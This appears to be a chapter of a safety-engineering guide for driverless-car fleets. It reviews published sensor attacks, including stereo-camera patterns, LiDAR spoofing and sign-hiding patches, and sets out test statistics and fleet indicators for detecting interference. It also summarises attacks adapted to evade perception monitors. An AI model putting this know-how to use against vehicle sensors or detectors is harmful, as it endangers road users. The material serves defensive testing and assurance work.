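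The team then adjusted the attacks to the distances at which this car must decide to brake, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. In one test at 35 mph, violations went from none of the ten runs to all ten, although the attack's overall success rate against that detector rose only from 41.0 to 62.3 percent.

Stop signs were also a favourable case for the car, and the zero result for them does not carry over to pedestrians. In simulation, a shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian caused collisions in about 47 percent of runs without any adjustment and in 82 percent with adjustment.

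*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), another survey, traces the steps from a sensor error to a crash and lists the conditions for each. For lasers that hide an object from a LiDAR, the conditions include the LiDAR dominating the sensor fusion and the attack continuing with little interruption. Engineers can use this list to decide what a test has to measure.

### Tests on commercial cars

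Simulated software may still differ from what carmakers sell. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three sign-hiding attacks on four recent commercial cars by driving them past altered signs on the roof of a parking garage. They designed the patterns on public models, without access to the cars' software. In the original papers, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar models. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack failed in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent.

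The other two combinations worked in all three runs, both against stop sign recognition in the same car. One used an attack with a reported success rate of only 18.9 percent. For an operator with a fleet of that car, the average of 6.67 percent would seriously understate the risk. The team drove at 5 mph in bright sun and judged success by the dashboard display, so the results do not show how a driverless car would have reacted.

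Part of the explanation for the low rate may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one to three seconds, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed every time the car might notice it, while an attack that shows a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has five independent chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with a probability of 50 percent:

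- Hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ = 3.1 percent
- Showing a fake sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9 percent

*Illusion of Depth* describes both kinds of effect. Making an obstacle appear too close is like showing a fake sign, because half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in the real-vehicle test. Making it appear too far away is more like hiding a sign, because a few correct readings might still let the car brake in time. The invented company should therefore expect needless braking (C2) to be easier to cause than a collision (C1), though a collision would be much worse.

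### How a negative result can expire

LiDAR research gives companies good reason not to assume from these results that most published attacks will fail on their cars. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested laser attacks on nine LiDAR models, after years of research concentrated on one, the VLP-16. They found that some earlier assumptions had overstated the threat and others had understated it.

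Earlier papers assumed that an attacker could place a chosen shape, such as a car, in the LiDAR's data. Of the models tested for this, it was possible only on the VLP-16. Newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses or mark the pulses so that they can recognise their own (fingerprinting), and both features make precise control practically impossible. On the VLP-16, however, researchers could place more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in earlier work. A cruder attack that makes real objects disappear also worked on newer sensors.

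The protection also depended on the software that processes the sensor's data. Random timing cut the average success of fake objects to 34 percent or less for most detection models, but one model trained on a different public dataset still detected the fake car every time. Two fleets with the same LiDAR could therefore get opposite results because their developers used different training data.

Fingerprinting still seemed to protect well against attacks that make objects disappear, since the 2023 attack removed at most about 20 percent of the points on two LiDARs that used fingerprinting. In early 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) presented an adjusted attack that removed 96 percent of the points on one of them and 100 percent on the other. An operator that had written "does not work on fingerprinting LiDARs"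 in its safety case in 2024 would have had to reopen the record within about a year.

Attacks on localisation, the software that works out where the car is, followed a similar pattern. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 m, more than the width of a typical lane, for three LiDAR-based methods on real vehicles. These laser attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) redesigned the attack to work there too, and also proposed a defence that uses the vehicle's motion sensors. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier experiments to argue that timing randomisation and fingerprinting are still not enough to prevent missed pedestrians.

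### Four stages of testing

The hypothetical company can test the stereo attack in four stages. The cost and time figures below are rough assumptions, except the time per pass on the track, which comes from the tests on commercial cars.

| Stage | What a result can refute | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged data | The claim that the software handles repeating patterns | How the car would react | Two or three days of engineering |
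| Simulation | The worry that an error of a given size and duration causes hard or late braking | Whether the pattern causes such an error | One or two weeks |
| Bench test on the real sensor | The claim that this camera is immune, or the worry that it is susceptible | What fusion and planning do with the error | Two days per camera model |
| Closed track | The claim or the worry about the whole car, in the tested conditions | Other speeds, light and versions of the car | About three minutes per pass, plus the track, a soft target and safety staff |

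In a replay, the current software processes stored sensor data. Engineers can edit a pattern into the left and right images, but the recorded car keeps driving even if the software decides to brake. An edited image may also fail to reproduce the sampling and calibration effects that Bhupathiraju and colleagues blame for the errors, so an edited pattern that causes no error is weak evidence that the attack fails on the vehicle. Recordings of real fences are better because the fleet's own cameras made them.

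Engineers can also run software on live data without letting it steer. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, did this in an Audi Q8. Small changes to the models' inputs moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 m, although all the models were accurate without them. The team made these changes inside the software and left the sensors alone, so the result is weak evidence about patterns on the road. But the same set-up would let the invented company test new fusion software against a real pattern without risking a wrong manoeuvre.

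A simulator can show how the car reacts to an attack, but the tester has to specify what error the pattern causes. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) measured the errors that mirrors cause in a real LiDAR, then used those measurements in the CARLA simulator. Guessing the error instead can make the results unreliable. When Sato and colleagues replaced an earlier paper's assumptions about laser accuracy with their own measurements, the simulated success rates changed by 70 percent on average. The company should therefore do the bench test before it relies on a simulation.

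The bench test needs a fair comparison. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* compares recordings of a scene taken first with clean glass covers on both lenses of a stereo camera, then with a scratched cover on one and nothing else changed. The invented company can do the same with a plain board and a patterned board at the same surveyed distance.

Track tests come closest to real driving, but they are hard to run at realistic speeds. In the 2025 LiDAR study, a car drove past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the attack on one newer LiDAR hid the pedestrian in at least 96 percent of cases until the car was 20 m away. In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed into an inflatable car when attacked and stopped 7 m short of it when not attacked. This vehicle had an older LiDAR and, for safety, drove at no more than 5 km/h. No single test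 combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and a self-driving car.

The same study shows why a track test needs runs without the attack. With one fingerprinting LiDAR at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded 50 percent of the time between 20 and 30 m from the pedestrian. Without the attack, the detector missed the pedestrian 51 percent of the time at that distance, so the attack may have contributed nothing there.

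It also helps to compare the car's behaviour before and during the attack in the same run. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used 13-second runs with small robot cars. In one test, a projector began showing false lane markings after five seconds. The steering changed strongly, while the processing time barely changed. The invented company can use the protocol but not the results, because the cars had one camera each and drove at 1 to 2 m/s. The results also can't be used as evidence about C1.2, since the cars had no second sensor to correct the camera.

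### Copied and adjusted attacks

An attack can fail in a test because the car resists it or because the testers reproduced it badly. In the 2023 simulator study, one sign-hiding attack fooled its detector only 5.2 percent of the time, even though its original authors had supplied the images. Wang and colleagues suspected that their version of the detector differed from the original. The simulated car stopped at every sign in that test too, but this is weak evidence that the car resists the attack, because the attack rarely fooled the detector.

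Before testing attacks on commercial cars, Wang and colleagues checked their copies of the attacks on the models used in the original papers. The copies had success rates of 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent, compared with the reported 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent. This check gives their negative results on the commercial cars more weight.

The invented company can run a similar check fairly cheaply, because the ZED2 and the RealSense D435 are commercial products. If its patterned board doesn't cause a large distance error on either camera, the engineers should fix the board before testing the fleet's cameras.

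Even an exact copy of a published attack may be the wrong test, because the original was designed for another camera. A serious attacker would adapt it, as the stop sign experiments did with great success. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adapts while driving. A vehicle ahead of the victim carries a screen on its back, monitors how the victim responds and changes the image accordingly. In CARLA, the attack diverted the victim to a destination of the attacker's choice on 34 of 39 routes. The victims relied mainly on cameras and the physical tests used a small model car, so this result can't be used to estimate the risk to a fleet with LiDAR and radar, but it does show that a test with one fixed pattern could miss much of what an adaptive attacker can do.

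The company therefore needs two kinds of test. Engineers should copy the published attack, and they should also search for the pattern that most misleads the fleet's own camera at the speeds and distances where braking decisions matter. A week is a reasonable minimum for the search, because the company assumed a follower would work for a week when it rescored the attack for D4. The engineers have calibration data that an outsider lacks, so they should record whether they used it. If an attack works only with that data, the car is still vulnerable, but fewer people could exploit it.

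### How many passes are enough

Suppose the attack succeeds with probability p each time a car passes the pattern. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher success rate would have produced n failures in a row less than 5 percent of the time. The table's last column applies the bound to the earlier example of a street that 40 of the fleet's cars use in a day.

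| Passes without a success | 95% upper bound | Events a day still possible with 40 passing cars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 25 |
| 10 | 26% | 10 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.4 |

Thirty clean passes may feel convincing, but they are compatible with almost four needless hard stops a day on that street.

The table also weakens the results for individual commercial cars. Wang and colleagues argue that they could not calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all three runs gave the same result, and that a few more runs would probably not change the outcome. They may be right about the outcome, but a bound on the success rate can be calculated even when every run gives the same result. Three failures rule out only success rates above 63 percent, and three successes rule out only rates below 37 percent. Their testing was still more careful than that of the two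 earlier studies of such attacks on commercial cars, which made one attempt per test.

Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to test 14 signs with three passes each, or about three minutes a pass. At that pace, 30 passes take an hour and a half, and 300 take 15 hours. They worried that the light would change during longer tests and make the attacks hard to compare. An operator has less reason to avoid changes in light, because its cars drive in all kinds of light. It should spread the passes over several days and show plain and patterned boards in random order.

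The formula assumes that the passes are independent. Two hundred frames from one pass are not 200 trials, and ten passes on one sunny afternoon may all fail for the same reason. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect:

effective passes = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of passes per session and r is the correlation between passes in the same session. With three sessions of ten passes and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 passes are equivalent to about 5.5 independent passes (30 ÷ 5.5), which raises the upper bound from 9.5 to about 42 percent.

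Each bound also applies only to the variant of the car that the company tested. Suppose some of its cars have the original stereo camera and others have a newer one, and that two software versions are in use during an update. That makes four variants, and reaching a 1 percent bound for each would take 1,200 passes, or about 60 hours. If the company split 300 passes evenly among them, the bound for each variant would be 3.9 percent.

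Whether an attack works also depends on parts of the vehicle outside perception. In the 2023 simulator study, Wang and colleagues tested one reproduced attack with different tracking and braking settings. The violation rate ranged from 0 to 50 percent, and was zero in the tests where the car could brake harder. Camera test results could therefore become invalid after a brake update.

The company can save time by testing every variant on the bench and in replay, then track-testing only the most susceptible one. This is reasonable as long as engineers remember that the camera with the largest error on the bench may not be in the car that brakes hardest. They shouldn't extrapolate from sales figures. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all the sales of five brands after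 testing one model from each of four.

### What the results mean for C1.1 and C1.2

Before testing, the company should write down what would justify each disposition and how many passes it will run. Otherwise a team can stop as soon as the results look good.

| Disposition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Refuted | The pattern works on a camera from the paper, but copied and adjusted attacks fail on every variant, with an upper bound below the limit set in advance |
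| Mitigated | The attack worked before a change to the car and fails after it, even when engineers adjust it to the change, and normal driving is no worse |
| Open | Anything else, including a failed attempt with too few passes or no proof that the pattern works |

A test can't by itself justify accepting a residual risk, which also depends on how much harm the company is willing to tolerate.

C1.1 (perception places obstacles within tolerance of their true distance) is the easier claim to test because bench tests can settle much of it. Suppose the company's board first produces a large error on a RealSense D435, and both of the fleet's cameras then place the board at about 13 m when it is 20 m away. D1 is then sustained. Uneventful drives cannot refute it, however many there are, so it stays open until the company fixes the error.

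Testing C1.2 (the other sensors correct an error in any one sensor) requires the fusion software and preferably the whole car. Engineers have to cause a distance error in the stereo camera while the LiDAR and radar work normally, and record which distance the software uses. Some systems combine raw sensor data, while others detect objects separately with each sensor and then match the results. In a system that matches results, a large distance error could make one obstacle look like two, with a phantom in front of the real one.

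Suppose testers run 30 track passes with each camera variant, at 40 km/h behind a soft dummy car. The cars with the original camera never brake hard without cause, but those with the newer camera do so twice. The logs show that the fusion software followed the stereo distance even though the LiDAR distance was correct. This sustains D2 and D3 for the 300 cars with the newer camera.

D2 and D3 stay open for the other 700 cars until the company has run more passes. Both events in the 60 passes involved the newer camera, but that would happen about a quarter of the time even if the two variants were equally susceptible (30/60 × 29/59 = 0.25). The upper bound for the original camera is also still 9.5 percent.

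The company also has to test the opposite error, where the dummy car appears too far away. If both variants stop in time on all 30 passes, the bound is again 9.5 percent. That is far too high for an error that could cause a collision, so this part of D3 stays open as well.

These tests mislead one sensor at a time, which is all that C1.2 covers. *SoK* includes a simulation in which an infrared laser and LiDAR spoofing together created a phantom object that both sensors seemed to confirm. Such an attack would cast doubt on C1 even if C1.2 were true, so it needs its own defeater.

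If the company installs a fix, it has to repeat the tests with and without the pattern. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, one countermeasure shifted the estimated distance by 7.8 percent in scenes without an attack, and another increased the distance error in one night-time attack from 32.4 to 37.8 percent. A fix with effects like these would not justify marking the attack "mitigated", even if it stopped the original pattern.

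The most serious mistake would be to close D1 after a weak replication. An engineer might print the pattern from the paper, drive one car past it three times, see nothing unusual and write "could not reproduce". But the pattern may have suited a different camera, nobody checked that it worked at all, and three passes can't rule out a success rate as high as 63 percent. Later readers would probably still trust the record more than an untested doubt, because it would look like a test result. A reviewer should reject any refutation that does not name the camera, software version, pattern, speeds, light and number of passes. The company can also use these details to decide when to reopen the record, for instance after a software update or when someone publishes a stronger version of the attack.

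## Indicators that could reveal attempted interference

On the track, a repeating pattern made some of the hypothetical company's cars brake hard. This result doesn't show whether anyone is using such a pattern on the roads where the cars drive. The company can look for signs of interference in the data its 1,000 cars record, but it has to decide beforehand which signs would count against the safety case.

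### What makes a measurement a safety performance indicator

Chapter 16 of UL 4600 covers safety performance indicators (SPIs). Their general description, performance metrics related to safety, is broad enough to cover almost anything. Koopman and Kane (2021) therefore proposed a narrower definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) quote it as the standard's own in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Under this definition, an SPI is a metric with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. The value must be measured, not theoretical. If it crosses the threshold, the claim is false, which Koopman and Kane call an SPI violation.

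A measurement without a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance indicator. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. They also mention a camera that misses 1 percent of objects. That rate seems relevant to safety, but nobody can tell whether it is acceptable without knowing how well the other sensors make up for the misses.

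Many SPIs are only meaningful when measured across a whole fleet. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million km. The invented fleet drives 52 million km a year, so it would average 0.52 incidents a year at that rate. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 41 percent (1 − e^−0.52), so a single incident is little evidence against the claim. The chance of three or more in a year is only about 1.6 percent, so that many would be a good reason to doubt it.

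An SPI violation shows that a claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can also fail while its SPI stays within the threshold. For example, if an SPI for C2 (the vehicle does not brake hard without cause) used only the fleet's yearly average, it would miss four needless hard stops on one street.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that tend to precede harm, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor or fail-safes that activate unexpectedly. According to Ratiu and colleagues, lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. This is especially sensible for attacks, because a company that counted only collisions would not detect a new attack until it had caused one.

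An SPI can use data from outside the cars. Koopman and Kane include metrics of process quality, which suit C3, the claim that known ways of interfering with the sensors take more effort than the assumed attacker can make. The company could count the published attacks that apply to its sensors and score below 20 for feasibility, and treat any count above zero as a violation. That SPI would have been violated when the head of security rescored *Illusion of Depth* at 12, before any car encountered the pattern.

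### The argument for relying on indicators

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, also builds its safety case around such measurements. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain that the company bases its criteria for acceptable risk on SPIs. They also argue that a thorough assessment has to cover the whole service, including dispatch and remote assistance.

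Ratiu and colleagues found that people who propose safety performance indicators (SPIs) often don't explain why the SPIs should keep a safety case valid. They wrote out the missing argument, in which the company has to define enough SPIs, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond adequately. It may respond by changing the safety case, the operation of the fleet or the cars.

They then listed eleven ways this argument could fail. For instance, engineers may not find the cause of a violation precisely enough to respond, or a leading indicator may give too little warning. To detect such failures, they proposed "meta-SPIs", which monitor the other SPIs. One responds when a crash occurs and no lower-level SPI gave a warning. Another responds when engineers can't find a conclusive cause, which could happen often with perception attacks because the attacker may have removed the object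 by then.

The most useful indicator here is a backlog measure, which triggers when the same safety performance indicator (SPI) is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the previous violation. Ratiu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the safety team is overloaded and that the company needs immediate contingency measures. Their proposal is at an early stage and they have not yet validated it, but the backlog measure is easy to implement and hard to dispute.

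UL 4600 also requires companies to link SPI data to the product version that produced it. The invented company needs this link because the track tests sustained D2 and D3 only for the 300 cars with the newer stereo camera. A fleet-wide average would dilute their results with those of the other 700. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) goes further by linking indicators to assumptions and evidence as well as to claims, which would help with C3 because it depends on an assumption about the attacker.

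Regulators are interested too. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding leading SPIs to the UN rules on automated driving and presented a study of two of them, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The study used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It tested how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving:

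| Indicator | Meaning | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Distance headway | Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 |
| Time to collision | Time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed | 0.832 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Both results are good, but the summary does not mention attacks, and an attack could corrupt both indicators.

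Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 20 m from a stationary obstacle, so the true time to collision is 2 seconds. If a pattern makes the stereo camera place the obstacle at 40 m, the car records 4 seconds, and the situation looks safer than it is. The company should therefore also calculate these indicators from LiDAR distances and treat a large gap between the two results as an alert.

### Six candidate indicators

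Engineers often can't directly measure what they most want to know. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect. The car can't count these failures directly, so engineers need a proxy, such as the perception model's uncertainty. The table lists proxies for interference.

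| Indicator | Claim it tests | Data needed | Benign causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree about an obstacle's distance | C1.1; also C1.2 if the car acts on the wrong distance | Each sensor's distance to the same object, with time and place | Glare, glass, fences, dirt, a camera out of calibration |
| An object appears, jumps or vanishes against physics | C1.1 | Object tracks and the car's own motion | Spray, steam, a lorry that hides a car and then reveals it |
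| Hard braking with no confirmed obstacle | C2 | Brake log and several seconds of raw data from every sensor | A pedestrian who steps back, a plastic bag, overcautious planning |
| Sensor saturation (too much light or signal to register detail) | C1.2 | Image brightness and LiDAR noise levels | Low sun, headlights, tunnel exits |
| A sign contradicts the map | None of the five | Sign readings and a dated map | Roadworks, a new speed limit, an old map |
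| Repeated events at one place | C3, indirectly | Location of every event above and the number of passes | Glass buildings, hill crests, busy junctions |

In this section, an alert is a single event of a kind listed in the table. One alert doesn't disprove a claim, because every kind of event listed can have harmless causes. An SPI violation occurs only when the number or rate of alerts crosses the company's threshold.

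The sign indicator tests none of the company's claims, because C1.1 covers distances and no claim covers reading signs correctly. Under Koopman and Kane's definition, the indicator isn't an SPI until the company adds a claim about sign reading. The company should add one, since a car that misreads a speed limit could hurt someone without misjudging any distance.

The most direct way to test for the stereo attack is to check whether the sensors disagree. *SoK* reports that camera attacks tend to cause wrong labels, LiDAR attacks wrong shapes or positions, and radar attacks wrong movement. It concludes that fusion software should look for contradictions between sensors. The stereo attack in *Illusion of Depth* is an exception because it targets cameras but causes a wrong position. The company should therefore compare distances between all the sensors, as well as comparing the labels from one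 with the positions from another.

The comparison also has to be fast. In the Florida test, half a second of wrong distance caused emergency braking, so an indicator that averages over two seconds could smooth the error away. Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* suggests that the rate at which several sensors fail together is also a useful measure. C1.2 relies on this rate being low.

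Physics checks don't need a second sensor. If an obstacle jumps from 20 m to 13.3 m between two frames taken 0.05 seconds apart, it would have had to move at 134 m/s (about 480 km/h) relative to the car. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a simpler check for objects that flicker in and out of successive frames, and another that turns highway code rules into logical tests. But if a pattern distorts the measured distance from the moment the obstacle comes into view, that distance may change smoothly and pass all these checks.

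Needless hard braking is easy to count, but it is a late sign of interference because the attack has already affected the car. The braking can also cause harm. Koopman's slides mention a low-speed shuttle in Ohio that made an emergency stop for a false alarm in 2020, injuring a passenger.

### Published detectors and how well they work

Researchers have automated several of these checks. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, which predicts where each object should be in the next LiDAR frame and looks for detections that don't match. It caught over 98 percent of fake vehicles. The paper reports 94.5 percent for CARLO, an earlier detector that checks whether the laser light behaves as it would around a solid object.

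*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested PointPillars and SECOND, two models that detect objects in LiDAR data, on recorded drives with added fake objects.

| Detector | False alarms | Fake cars caught | Fake cyclists caught | Fake pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

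CARLO raised an alarm almost as often on clean frames as on attacked ones, so it performed no better than chance. It was designed for fainter fake objects but did little better on those. 3D-TC2 still caught nearly all the fake cars, but its success with cyclists depended on which detection model the car used. An operator that chooses an attack detector by its main reported figure could get a very different result on its own cars.

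Cho and colleagues' own detector, ADoPT, caught more than 85 percent of the fake objects with a false alarm rate below 10 percent. It shifts the raw LiDAR points from earlier frames to where they should be now, compares them with the new frame and flags any cluster that has no match in the earlier frames. The evaluation may favour ADoPT somewhat because its inventors ran it.

Checks of this kind work best when a fake object first appears. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated LiDAR attacks, keeps each phantom car in place for 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds. Existing equipment can sustain an attack for several seconds, and current multi-frame detection models use at most 32 frames. A phantom that lasts that long may develop a consistent history.

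End-to-end driving systems, in which one model turns sensor data into steering and braking, are harder to check because they may produce no list of objects. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two such systems in the CARLA simulator. The attacks were sound waves that blur the image, electromagnetic interference and digitally added ghost objects. Driving scores fell by up to 99 percent, and disturbing the images about twice a second was sometimes enough to cause dangerous driving.

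Sahu and colleagues' detector compares three overlapping camera views with each other and with the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. An older detector, CyberDet, wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of the clean samples in the same test. However, Sahu and colleagues trained their detector on the same three attacks used in the test, and it can only label an image as clean or as one of those three. The test therefore doesn't show how it would classify a repeating pattern on the back of a lorry.

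A company could instead look for driving errors, whatever their cause. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors meant to predict when an end-to-end planner's path would be wrong by more than 2 m on average. A monitor that read the planner's internal data had an AUC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own state, its driving command and the planned path had an AUC of 0.924. An operator may therefore be able to build a good failure monitor from ordinary logs, without access to a supplier's model.

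A monitor with a good AUC can still raise too many alerts to manage, however. In the same study, a monitor for a road-mapping model had an AUC of 0.825 and flagged 33.2 percent of frames. The average error was 0.649 m in the flagged frames and 0.429 m in the rest. Many of the flags therefore made little practical difference. The study also did not test any attacks.

Published detection rates are least reliable against attackers who know about the detector. PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion matches the camera's label for it, so a "pedestrian" moving like a car raises an alarm. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports an attack on camera drones that was designed to evade PercepGuard, which flagged it only 2.8 percent of the time, below the 5 percent false-alarm rate PercepGuard's designers reported. Even against attackers unaware of it, PercepGuard had a moderate F1 score of 0.781 (1 is perfect)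 on 147 attack sequences in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023).

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested a monitor that compares a robot arm's written plan with its movements. Its AUC was 0.996 against a simple attack but 0.493, about chance, against one adapted to the monitor. Sahu and colleagues point out that adapting their three attacks would require very precise sound or radio signals. That is a fair argument for those attacks but a weaker one for printed patterns, since an attacker can test as many of those as they like at home.

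### One real attempt among a thousand alerts

Suppose the invented fleet's sensors disagree for harmless reasons once per 1,000 km. For a single car, that means about one alert a week. For the fleet it means 1,000 a week, or one every ten minutes. If someone also makes one real attempt a week and it causes one alert, only 1 alert in 1,001 is real, even with a detector that never misses:

share of alerts that are real = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alarms)

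Reviewing 1,000 alerts a week at half an hour each would take 500 hours, the work of twelve or thirteen people. A reviewer who has already attributed 400 alerts to glare will probably attribute the next one to glare too. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate of benign alerts would have to fall by a factor of a thousand, to one per million km.

No published result comes close to showing such a rate. If the cars average 30 km/h, the fleet drives about 33,000 hours, or 120 million seconds, a week. The next table assumes one check per second.

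| False-alarm rate per check | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Upper limit reported for ADoPT | 12 million |
| 2.5% | CyberDet on clean samples | 3 million |
| 0.17% | Highest rate compatible with a perfect score on 1,780 clean samples | 200,000 |
| 1 in 120,000 | One alert per 1,000 km | 1,000 |

The third row uses the same 95 percent bound as the track tests (1 − 0.05^(1/1,780)). Sahu and colleagues' detector may be much better than this, but 1,780 clean samples are too few to show it. One patch of glare would trigger many checks in a row, and the company could merge these into one alert. That would reduce the totals considerably, but they would still be unmanageable.

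An operator can measure false alarms far better than a laboratory can. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector raises no more than one alert per 1,000 km, the operator needs about 3,000 km without an alert. Its fleet drives that far in half an hour, but the operator should run the detector silently for several months, because half an hour covers only one kind of weather.

The company can also set the threshold without examples of attacks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes an attack detector for robots, with a threshold set to keep false alarms below 5 percent on clean images with added patches of random noise. With that threshold, the detector caught 97.8 percent of attacks on one robot model and 93.8 percent on another, with false alarm rates of 1.7 and 0.9 percent on clean images. The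 invented company could use images of fences, wet roads and low sun in place of the noisy images.

These rates are also why the company should keep fleet indicators separate from anything that stops a car. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to a detected attack by stopping safely. At one false alarm per 1,000 km, this would cause 1,000 needless stops a week and damage C2 more than most attackers could. It would also let attackers stop a car by setting off the detector.

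Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves the car less distance to brake. *AdROD* (2026) tests a defence that confirms an attack on a stop sign only after the sign has been missing for several frames, and the car travels further during this delay at high speed. A fleet indicator can wait days for evidence because it is used to test the safety case, not to control the car.

### Alerts that cluster in one place

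A single alert reveals little, but several at the same place are more suspicious because an object beside the road affects one car after another. Suppose the company divides its road network into 5,000 segments. If the 1,000 weekly alerts fall on them at random, the average is 0.2 per segment. The probability of exactly k alerts on a segment then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^−0.2 × 0.2^k ÷ k!

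If 1,000 alerts a week fall at random across 5,000 segments, the probability that a given segment gets four or more in a week is about 0.000057. Across all segments, this gives 0.28 chance clusters a week, or one every three and a half weeks. With a threshold of five, the rate drops to 0.011 a week, or one in about 20 months. Even a team that can't review 1,000 alerts a week could easily look into one cluster a month.

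But the higher threshold misses more attacks. If 40 cars pass a misleading object and half of them record a disagreement, the 20 alerts exceed either threshold. If only one pass in ten causes an alert, the chance of four or more alerts is 58 percent and the chance of five or more is 37 percent. If the attacker removes the object after ten cars, the chance of four or more alerts drops to 1.3 percent.

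Both thresholds look this good only because the calculation spreads harmless alerts at random, but in practice they cluster. A low sun blinds every car driving west on the same street at the same hour, and a glass building reflects laser pulses much like the mirrors that researchers use to deceive LiDAR. Schubert and colleagues also note that perception quality varies with the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. The table shows how much this clustering matters.

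| Threshold | Alerts spread at random | Bad weather triples all alerts | Half of the 1,000 alerts fall on 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 clusters a week | 116 | 88 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 17 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 2 | 56 |

If only 2 percent of the segments attract half of the alerts, the threshold of five produces about 5,000 times as many false clusters as the simple calculation predicts. Heavy traffic can also produce false clusters, because a street with ten times the average number of passes will collect about ten times as many harmless alerts. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* calls for data on context and exposure and for normalising the results. For the invented company, this means counting alerts per pass as well as per week.

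A better method is to compare each segment with its own history. On the 100 difficult segments, which average five alerts a week, a threshold of 15 would reduce chance clusters to about 0.02 a week across all 100. However, an attack there would have to cause about ten extra alerts to reach the threshold, so an attacker could hide among the alerts that a glass building already causes. The history also goes out of date. The sun is lower in December than in June, and alerts from a newly finished glass building would look like a new attack until someone inspected the site.

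Investigators can also compare cars that have the older stereo camera with cars that have the newer one. If the newer-camera cars brake hard at a place where the older ones only record a disagreement, the pattern would match what happened on the track. Glare might also affect the two cameras differently, so this would only be a hint of interference, but it would give investigators somewhere to start.

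### Attacks that leave no alert

An attacker who deceives every relevant sensor in the same way causes no disagreement between them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates such an attack on a camera and a LiDAR, with an 85.5 percent success rate against a common LiDAR detection model. The attack needs synchronised equipment that nobody has yet built, and timing, weather and sensor noise may make it much less effective on a road. But a single physical object, which needs no synchronisation, can also fool both sensors, according to an account of work from 2021 in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

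The indicator for hard braking would miss such a phantom too, because the camera and the LiDAR both detect the obstacle. Radar data might contradict them, and so might data from a car in the opposite lane that shows an empty road at the same moment, if the company compares data between cars. If neither check finds a discrepancy, the log looks the same as one from a stop for a real obstacle.

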